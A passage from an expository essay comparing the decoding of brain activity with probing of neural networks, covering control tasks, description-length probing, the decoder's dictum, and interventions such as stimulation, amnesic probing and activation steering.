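| Find out how the activity is organised | Either | Set by the hypothesis, and preferably simple |

Someone who wants to predict a disease from brain scans has no reason to avoid a complicated decoder if it works on new patients. The decoder's form matters when the goal is to test how information is represented, because it specifies the hypothesis being tested. As an example, Ivanova and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's linear probes, which test whether classes become linearly separable.

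A predictor with unlimited expressivity can also mislead researchers when they compare sets of properties. It will almost certainly predict a language model's activations better from a list of every letter of every word than from the grammar alone, but this reveals little about how the model represents language.

### How much a linear classifier can fit

With 256 sites and four time bins, the IT classifier had 1,025 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. To separate m responses with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it is enough to solve

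w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, m

These are m linear equations with 1,025 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), there is a solution for any labels as long as m is at most 1,025. Showing each of 77 pictures ten times gives only 770 points, so an experimenter could label each response by coin toss and still find a hyperplane that separated the two classes. Even with 2,050 points, half of all possible labellings would have a separating hyperplane.

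In practice, regularisation reduces this flexibility, and Hung and colleagues call regularisation critical when there are many inputs. Held-out data would also reveal a classifier that had only fitted coin tosses, because it would be at chance on new showings. But if every showing of a picture has the same random label, the classifier can succeed on new showings by recognising the picture.

With 256 sites, Hung and colleagues identified the exact picture on 72% of held-out showings. A decoder that identified pictures this well and then looked up each one's group in a random list of eight groups would be right on those 72%, and by luck on about 11% of the rest, for a total of about 75%. This is six times the chance level of 12.5%, even though the groups are meaningless. A linear classifier trained directly on the random groups might do worse, because looking up the group is an extra, nonlinear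 step. Still, the 94% accuracy for real categories is much less impressive when compared with 75% instead of 12.5%.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector of 1,024 numbers, the same size as the IT classifier's input. The probes classified each word as one of 45 parts of speech.

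For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be an adverb, for instance. Since the labels follow no grammatical rule, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
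|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to ten intermediate sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on the real task may come from the probe's expressivity. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs or units during training, did not reliably make the nonlinear probes more selective.

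Hewitt and Liang also found that the nonlinear probe made one kind of mistake more often than the linear probe. For example, it labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name into a distinction that ELMo itself hadn't made.

A harder task is to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The simplest probe was 89.0% accurate on this task, and a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. Hewitt and Liang think some information about sentence structure may be available only to nonlinear probes. But the hidden-layer probe scored higher on the control task, at 93.0%, so researchers who need a nonlinear probe should restrict it carefully.

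Hewitt and Liang's control is similar in design to the random groups of pictures in the 2005 IT experiment, although they relate their method to earlier machine-learning research instead. In both studies, researchers give random labels to familiar items, pictures in the IT experiment and words in Hewitt and Liang's, and keep each item's label fixed, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the item. But a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, whereas a picture's response vector changes from one showing to the next mainly because of noise.

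Hung and colleagues used their control to test whether their categories matched real groupings in the IT responses, while Hewitt and Liang used theirs to measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe. The 2005 paper by Hung and colleagues reports only that random groups made accuracy substantially worse, so we can't calculate a selectivity to compare with ELMo's.

### What a control task measures

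A probe can memorise a word's random label in a control task only if it can recognise the word from its vector, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn the task, because the labels are random. In their results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control accuracy of 75.7% on vectors from an untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The probe and the random labels didn't change, so the differences must come from the vectors.

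*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption. Its method prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier on the model's vectors. The method was 74.48% accurate on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although another comparison in the paper had suggested the opposite.

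Belinkov notes that random labels work for words because the same words occur repeatedly. It is less clear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences, since sentences rarely repeat.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes to predict the labels. They imagined a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender had to send the labels in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes one bit. At a probability of 0.99, it takes about 0.014 bits.

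The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the message also has to cover the cost of obtaining one. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all later labels y, with p(y) the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct one. A probe that learns the rule from few examples makes the message short.

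Voita and Titov tested a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control task | Length, real labels (kilobits) | Length, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took almost twice as many bits to encode. In layer 1, the real labels took about 0.1 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe.

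A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that don't shorten the total message, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the probe's size by hand. In the probe of layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the probe's settings.

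Selectivity and description length can still disagree. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on layer 2 (31.4, against 26.0 on layer 1), but the real labels had a shorter description in layer 1. A word's identity helps predict its part of speech. A layer scores lower on selectivity if a probe can easily recognise words from its vectors, whereas anything that makes the labels easier to predict shortens the description. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether we count information about word identity.

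### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. In their view, the aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a property T. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the representation, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits. Suppose H(T) is 3 bits. A linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the representation carries at least 2.5 bits about the property, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits raises that minimum to 2.7 bits. Apart from sampling error, neither probe can overestimate the true amount, so the probe with the lower loss gives the better estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask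 whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT, another language model, with a control that kept each word's identity but discarded its context. For parts of speech, their estimate was higher for BERT than for the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher for BERT in every language, but by at most 12%. They infer that parts of speech depend mostly on the word itself and so are not a very informative test. Belinkov reports that later work found this kind of control almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's.

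Pimentel and colleagues are right about the amount of information, but their argument implies that this amount is nearly useless for studying a network. If BERT produces different vectors for every sentence, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. They point this out themselves and call for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Limiting the probe's expressivity is one way to define this, so researchers who want to know what information is explicit in a layer still have a reason to use simple probes.

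How much information is present is a more interesting question in the brain, because noise destroys some of the information along the way. The most accurate decoder gives the best estimate of how much survives in the recorded activity, but an expressive decoder needs many training examples, and brain recordings provide few.

### Noise, missing neurons and pooled sessions

The same accuracy can mean different things in a brain and a network, even when the classifiers are identical, partly because of noise. Suppose a classifier's weighted sum averages +1 for faces and −1 for cars, and noise gives it a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The classifier will be right about 84% of the time when it uses one showing of each image. Averaging the responses to four showings halves the noise and raises accuracy to about 98%, although the neurons represent faces and cars as before. In a network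 without noise, the same two averages would give 100%.

A decoder can also lose accuracy because the electrodes missed the most informative neurons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore warn that when a decoder is above chance but far from perfect, it is hard to tell whether its errors come from the measurements or from classes that aren't linearly separable. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit in a layer without noise. If a fully trained linear probe still makes errors on its training data, the classes in those data are not linearly separable in that layer. Errors on new data may only mean that the probe had too few training examples. If the researcher uses only some of the units, as Alain and Bengio did with Inception v3, errors on the training data could come from the missing units instead.

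High accuracy can be more informative when only some of the neurons are recorded. Hung and colleagues sampled their sites at random, so their 94% accuracy was evidence that the information is widely spread. A probe trained on a complete network layer might reach the same accuracy using only a handful of units. To get similar evidence from a network, a researcher would have to train probes on random samples of its units.

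Pooling sites from different sessions can also make accuracy too low. Suppose neuron A's response is a signal plus noise, and neuron B's response is the same noise without the signal. A classifier that subtracts B from A recovers the signal perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a similar example with voxels to show that a classifier may give a large weight to a measurement that carries no information on its own. If the experimenter records A and B on different days, their noise no longer matches, so subtracting B no longer removes the noise from A.

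Combining neurons recorded on different days can also make decoding accuracy too high. If two neurons carry the same signal and share the same noise, averaging their simultaneous responses doesn't reduce the noise. When the neurons are recorded on different days, their noise is independent, so averaging removes some of it. Network activations don't have this problem, because the researcher reads all the units at once.

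The largest practical difference between decoding neurons and probing networks is the number of examples. Hung and colleagues had 1,024 inputs from IT but only 539 training examples, about half the number that a hyperplane can fit however they are labeled. Voita and Titov exceeded that limit more than 900 times over, with 950,028 training examples for the 1,024 inputs from ELMo. A perfect fit to the training data would therefore be almost no evidence of linear structure in IT but strong evidence of it in ELMo, provided that the labels reflect more than the identity of each word. Researchers who study networks usually have enough data to train a more expressive probe, so they need another reason to choose a linear one.

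## From decoded to represented to used

Suppose a classifier can tell from a monkey's IT activity, or from one layer of a network, whether a picture shows a face. Researchers in both fields tend to build the same chain of claims on such a result:

1. The classifier predicts a property Y from activity it wasn't trained on.
2. The activity therefore carries information about Y.
3. The system therefore represents Y.
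4. The system therefore uses Y to do its task.

Authors don't always distinguish between these claims. Belinkov collected phrases from probing papers and found that authors took a successful probe as a sign that information was of good quality, readable or extractable, or even of how the network does its task. They often left these terms undefined.

### From accuracy to information

The move from accuracy to information is close to a mathematical proof. If two classes are equally common and a classifier is right with probability a on new data, the activity X satisfies

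I(X;Y) ≥ 1 + a·log₂ a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

The activity must carry at least 0.19 bits of information about Y if the classifier is 75% accurate, 0.53 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 100%. The classifier computes its answer from the activity, so by the data processing inequality the answer can't carry more information about Y than the activity does. This inference can fail only if luck or leaks between training and test data inflated the measured accuracy.

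But the information depends on the set of pictures. If every face in the set is brighter than every car, a light meter pointed at the screen carries a full bit of information about which is showing, though we wouldn't say it represents faces. The experimenter can remove this information by varying brightness independently of category, but must first recognize that brightness could matter.

fMRI also measures neural activity indirectly. *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (Vilarroya, 2013) lists four assumptions behind reading the mind from brain scans. One is that the blood-oxygen signal is a marker of neural activity. Another is that the pattern a classifier identifies corresponds to a representation, which researchers who use electrodes or probe networks often assume too.

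### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. A thermometer on an office wall carries information about the temperature, but if it isn't connected to the heating, it plays no such role in the heating system.

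They reconstruct the argument for the dictum as follows. If the brain represents a property in a pattern of activity, some later stage must be able to decode it. A linear classifier computes roughly what a neuron in that stage would, so it can stand in for the stage. If the classifier can decode the property, the information must be in a form the brain can use.

The weak point is the idea that the classifier can stand in for the neurons. Both may compute weighted sums, but with completely different weights. Training gives the classifier the weights that best separate the experimenter's classes, so the classifier uses any difference in the data that helps, even one that no neuron responds to. Ritchie and colleagues call such classifiers "informationally greedy". Vision researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers for this reason, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear ones have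 the same fault.

One of their examples is visual motion, which Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in the human counterpart of MT. Yet most MT neurons prefer a direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of V1 neurons. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly identify V1 as the motion specialist. Decoding can also fail when a representation exists. Dubois and colleagues (2015) compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings in the face areas of macaques. In the front face areas, the neurons clearly distinguished individual faces, but a classifier trained on the fMRI data could not.

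Ritchie and colleagues cite several papers that seem to rely on the dictum, including the 2005 IT experiment, in which Hung and colleagues described their approach as a way to characterize the information "represented in a cortical area". But Hung and colleagues also warned that the brain may not decode IT activity the way their classifier does, so they may have meant "represented" in a weaker sense.

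The motion and face examples come from fMRI, where the classifier reads a blood signal that neurons never receive. The argument is weaker for electrode recordings, because other neurons do receive the recorded spikes. It is weaker still for networks, where the next layer receives the same numbers as the probe. It still has some force there, because the next layer may weight those numbers very differently from the probe.

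Decodability can also be only weak evidence that an area represents a property. Suppose, using invented rates, that a classifier succeeds for 90% of the properties an area represents and 60% of those it doesn't. If we start with a 50% probability that the area represents a given property, a successful classifier raises it only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the classifier succeeded for only 5% of unrepresented properties, the probability would rise to about 95%. Successful decoding is therefore stronger evidence when the experimenter has ruled out more of the alternative explanations for it.

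Some philosophers accept the move from information to representation more readily. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If representing is just carrying information, a successful probe bears directly on what a language model represents. This view has difficulty explaining mistakes. In Fred Dretske's theory, a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining, so a state that merely carried information could never be wrong. Other definitions of information may avoid this problem.

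It is also hard to say which property a pattern represents, since many properties may be decodable from it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Suppose a population has one unit for each digit from 0 to 9. A decoder that adds up the five units for odd digits gets the last binary digit right every time. A researcher might conclude that the population represents numbers in binary, although none of its units represents a binary digit.

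### What classifiers read from V1

Ritchie and colleagues rely most on the example of edge orientation in V1. Physiologists know from single-neuron recordings that V1 represents orientation, so decoding should be a reliable guide to representation here if it is anywhere. Kamitani and Tong attributed their success in decoding orientation from fMRI to a slightly uneven mix of orientation columns in each voxel.

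*A Global Orientation Map in the Primary Visual Cortex (V1)* sets out a rival explanation, which Freeman and colleagues defended in 2011, that the classifier depends on a pattern much coarser than columns. V1 maps the visual field, and at each place on the map it responds slightly more strongly to lines that point toward the centre of gaze. Suppose one voxel covers a region to the right of the centre and another covers a region above it. Horizontal stripes might then evoke a response of 11 in the first voxel and 10 in the second, and vertical stripes the reverse. The sign of the difference gives the orientation, whatever the columns inside each voxel look like.

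Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, replied with stimuli designed to rule out such maps, including gratings tilted symmetrically about the vertical and horizontal, and could still decode the orientation. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, then looked at a small patch of V1 using voxels two millimetres wide. Voxels with reliably opposite preferences were mixed together within the patch, and either set alone was enough to decode the orientation. A smooth map across V1 can't fully explain this, because it would give neighbouring voxels similar preferences.

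The edge of the picture could also make a voxel respond differently to two orientations, even if its neurons had no overall preference, because the pattern where the stripes meet the edge depends on their orientation. Roth, Heeger and Merriam made this case in a 2018 paper. De Lange and Ekman wrote in *Framing orientation selectivity* (2018), a commentary on that paper, that the debate was continuing.

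So decoding studies of V1 reached a true conclusion, but the classifier may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the columns. Researchers would find such a mismatch much harder to notice in an area where nobody has recorded from single neurons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes information available to the experimenter from information available to the rest of the cortex. For example, an experimenter can compare voxels at opposite ends of V1, which a neuron that receives input from only one small patch of V1 can't do.

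### Criteria for a language model

Researchers can change a network's activations precisely, so a definition of representation can include the effects of those changes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for when a layer's activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

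A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test for use, Harding would change an activation h into a(h) so that the information about the property is gone, and check whether the network's output gets worse. She can't look up how the later layers decode the property, so she lets probes stand in for them. Every successful probe g that plausibly resembles the later layers must become less certain:

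H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the uncertainty, in bits, of the probe's prediction. If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 95%, H is 0.29 bits. If the change lowers that probability to 50%, H rises to 1 bit.

The change must also preserve information about other properties. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT should rate "waves" as more likely than "wave". Suppose we remove the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and BERT then rates the two verbs as equally likely. This would suggest that BERT used that information, but the same change might also have scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, which alone could explain the result. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties make nearly the same predictions as before.

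A similar test would detect misrepresentation. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could adjust the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the researcher was right.

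Harding acknowledges that experiments can only approximate these tests, because nobody can check every plausible probe and every other property. She also leaves open which probes count as plausible stand-ins.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general. On Harding's account, a layer could represent grammatical number when BERT fills in a blank but not when it performs a different task on the same sentence, even if the activations were identical. This limitation seems acceptable for explaining one behaviour, but serious for describing what a model represents in general. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

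If the definition of representation includes use, showing that a system represents a property requires the same evidence as showing that it uses the property. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly hold that a pattern of brain activity represents something if the pattern's function is to convey information about it to later regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. Someone who holds an informational theory can call the pattern a representation before showing that the system uses it, but still has to find out whether it does.

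### Comparing the decoder with behaviour

A simple test of whether a system uses the information we decode from it is whether the decoder and the system succeed and fail together. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, who scanned people while they judged shapes. The researchers could decode the category of the shape both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, the object area mentioned earlier. In the early areas, the patterns were about equally informative whether the person answered correctly or not. In the lateral occipital complex, the researchers could decode category only on correct trials.

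The lateral occipital complex is therefore a better candidate for the source of the answers, but the result doesn't prove that it is the source. Lapses of attention on some trials could have both weakened the pattern there and caused the mistakes, without the pattern affecting the answers. Ritchie and colleagues add that V1 activity can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion. They don't conclude that V1 represents what the person perceives, because activity there can influence later areas that do.

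Their preferred test links the layout of the activity to a psychological model in which decisions are slower when the evidence is close to the boundary between two answers. The distance of a response vector from a classifier's boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In the first section, the classifier with weights 1 and −1 labelled the responses (9, 7) and (3, 2) as faces. They are 1.4 and 0.7 from the boundary, so the second decision should take longer. In experiments by Ritchie, Carlson and colleagues, people reacted more slowly when their brain activity was closer to the boundary.

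Ritchie and colleagues argue that this makes it implausible that the information is in a format the brain can't use. But it doesn't show that behaviour depends on the area. Suppose an area sends an exact copy of its activity to a second area that has no influence on the response. Distances in the second area would predict reaction times just as well.

Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) compared decoders with behaviour more broadly, using 64 object recognition tests. They measured people's accuracy on each test and recorded from V4 and IT in monkeys that saw the same images. They then trained decoders for each test and checked which kinds did well and badly on the same tests as people. This is more demanding than matching average accuracy, because a decoder could be right as often as people overall but do badly on different tests. Decoders that used pixels, a simulated V1 or V4 recordings predicted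 the human pattern poorly. Learned weighted sums of IT firing rates predicted it accurately, and Majaj and colleagues estimated that about 60,000 IT neurons, with firing rates averaged over 100 milliseconds, would be enough to match human performance.

The result supports the idea that primates recognise objects through something like a weighted sum of IT activity. But the neurons were recorded in monkeys and used to predict people's answers, so their activity can't have caused those answers. The inference depends on human brains having a similar population of neurons and using it in the same way.

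In artificial networks, researchers can control what the task requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. As Belinkov explains, they built training sets in which a chosen property, such as tense, had the same value in every example. This made the property useless for the task, but probes could still recover it from the trained networks, partly because the pretrained word vectors already contained such properties. In another experiment, with artificial data, they inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, and probes recovered that too.

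A network can pass on a property simply because nothing in training removes it. If a layer multiplies its input by an invertible matrix, every property that was linearly decodable from the input remains linearly decodable from the output, whether or not the network uses it.

Other comparisons have given mixed results. Belinkov cites a study in which the accuracy of probes didn't match the performance of the translation systems they were applied to. Another found that the layers with the best probe accuracy weren't those that mattered most when researchers trained the model further on the same property. But Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property was to extract, measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it.

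In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the activity of V1 neurons in freely running mice. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on them to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. Across eight kinds of network, those that predicted the neurons better tended to have higher probe accuracy (a correlation of 0.79). But two networks with nearly equal prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, had probe accuracies of 78% and 61%. So networks can apparently predict neural activity about equally well even when orientation is easier to decode linearly from one than from another. The probe results don't show whether the first network uses the extra information or merely has it.

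### Stimulating and silencing inferior temporal cortex

A more direct test of use is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky did this in 2006 with monkeys that had to decide whether a noisy picture showed a face. On some trials, the researchers passed a small current through an electrode in IT to activate the neurons around its tip. If those neurons normally responded more to faces than to other objects, the monkeys chose "face" more often. Stimulation at other sites didn't have this effect. The effect was larger at more selective sites and also depended on the size of the face-selective cluster and the timing of the current.

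We would expect this if the monkey's decision depended on a weighted sum. In the two-neuron example, Car A evokes 2 and 4 spikes, so x₁ − x₂ is −2 and the classifier outputs "car". If a current adds three spikes to neuron 1, the difference becomes +1 and the output changes to "face". Stimulating a neuron with a weight of zero would not change the output.

Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) instead used a drug to briefly inactivate regions of IT a few millimetres across while monkeys did several object recognition tasks. The monkeys got worse at some tasks but not others, mainly for objects on the side of the visual field opposite the inactivated hemisphere. Inactivating different regions impaired different tasks, and nearby regions produced more similar impairments. Rajalingham and DiCarlo could also use how well the neurons in each region distinguished the objects to predict which tasks would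 be impaired.

Adding activity at a face-selective site was enough to shift the monkeys' decisions, and removing a region's activity made recognition worse. Neither experiment would meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged. The IT sites in the 2005 experiment carried information about position and size as well as category, so silencing neurons removes all three kinds of information at once. An electric current activates many neurons together, in a pattern that a picture might never produce.

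An intervention can still leave open which later area receives the information. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, point out that decoding a variable from a brain region doesn't imply that the region communicates it to others, because the variable may be correlated with an intermediate result of some other computation. They prove that in a broad class of model networks, a linear readout can recover what a nonlinear one would, although the network may need one more internal dimension, similar to the third unit added to the two light sensors. Their theorem explains how a brain could rely on linear readouts, but only experiments can show whether a given area does.

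### Removing or shifting a direction in a network

In a network, researchers can remove what a linear probe reads and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the probe has weights w, they subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

With the weights 1 and −1 from the two-neuron example, the result is

| Picture | Before | w·x | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | (4, 2) | 2 | (3, 3) |
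| Face B | (7, 5) | 2 | (6, 6) |
| Car A | (2, 4) | −2 | (3, 3) |
| Car B | (5, 7) | −2 | (6, 6) |

Face A and Car A now have identical vectors, so no decoder can tell them apart. Brightness still distinguishes the A pictures from the B pictures.

A large network usually carries a property in more than one direction, so a new probe can often still decode the property after one direction is removed. Elazar and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a linear probe, removed its direction, trained another, and continued until linear probes no longer worked. They called the method amnesic probing, and used it to remove properties such as parts of speech from BERT. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, to tell whether the harm came from losing the property or just from losing many dimensions.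 A probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property harmed BERT's word predictions.

Removing a direction can also mislead if the probe has learned the wrong one. Suppose we train the classifier only on Face B, which is bright, and Car A, which is dark. A support vector machine then uses weights in the ratio 5 to 1, which mix category and brightness. Removing that direction turns both vectors into about (−0.7, 3.5). If a later stage measures only brightness, as x₁ + x₂, its outputs for Face B and Car A change from 12 and 6 to 2.8 for both. Because the stage can no longer distinguish the two pictures, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it used category.

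Instead of removing a property, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) corrected it. They had trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. If the probe was wrong, they calculated how a small change in the activations would reduce its error, and moved the activations in that direction. For a linear probe with two classes, the step is

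h′ = h + η(1 − p)·y·w

where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class, y is +1 or −1 for that class, and η sets the size of the step. Take the car that evoked the response (6, 5), which the two-neuron classifier labelled a face. If we convert its sum into a probability in the usual way, it gives "car" a probability of 27%. One step with η = 1 moves the response to about (5.3, 5.7), and the probability of "car" rises to 61%.

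The probe was bound to improve, since the researchers chose the step for that purpose. Improvement in the language model's predictions is a better test, because the model had no part in training the probe. According to Belinkov, the corrections had little effect on these predictions in general, but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that the model's later stages used the information the probe had found.

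Nanda and colleagues did something similar with the Othello network from the previous section, moving its activations along the direction that distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The network's predictions of legal moves changed as if the pieces had switched owners, so the direction was not merely decodable.

Shifting activations along a direction is now a common technique called steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers it as a way to control language models. They credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations, but warn that researchers still need to consider what conclusions its presence can support.

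### What an intervention leaves undecided

Even a precise intervention may not show where the system processes a property. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a network's performance even if the network doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later. Similarly, cutting the optic nerve prevents object recognition, but this doesn't show that the retina recognises objects.

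If an intervention has no effect, the system may still use the information, because it may have a second copy. Suppose two groups of units each return +1 for a face and −1 for a car, and a later unit classifies the image by the sign of their sum. For a face, the sum is 2. Silencing one group reduces it to 1, and the answer is still "face". A researcher who silenced each group separately would find that neither was needed, but silencing both would make the sum 0 for faces and cars alike. In a brain, other areas may also compensate, so a small deficit after inactivation is weak evidence that a region contributes little.

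Even if an intervention has an effect, the system may not normally work that way. Stimulating neurons with a current or adding a direction to a network's activations can produce a pattern of activity that no picture or sentence would, and later stages may react to it in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Smaller interventions reduce this risk but make the effect harder to detect.

Researchers can reduce these ambiguities by using the decoder to predict an intervention's effect beforehand. Almost any damage will make an animal or a network perform worse. A result like Rajalingham and DiCarlo's is much harder to attribute to general damage, because the neurons' ability to distinguish particular objects predicted which tasks the monkeys would fail.
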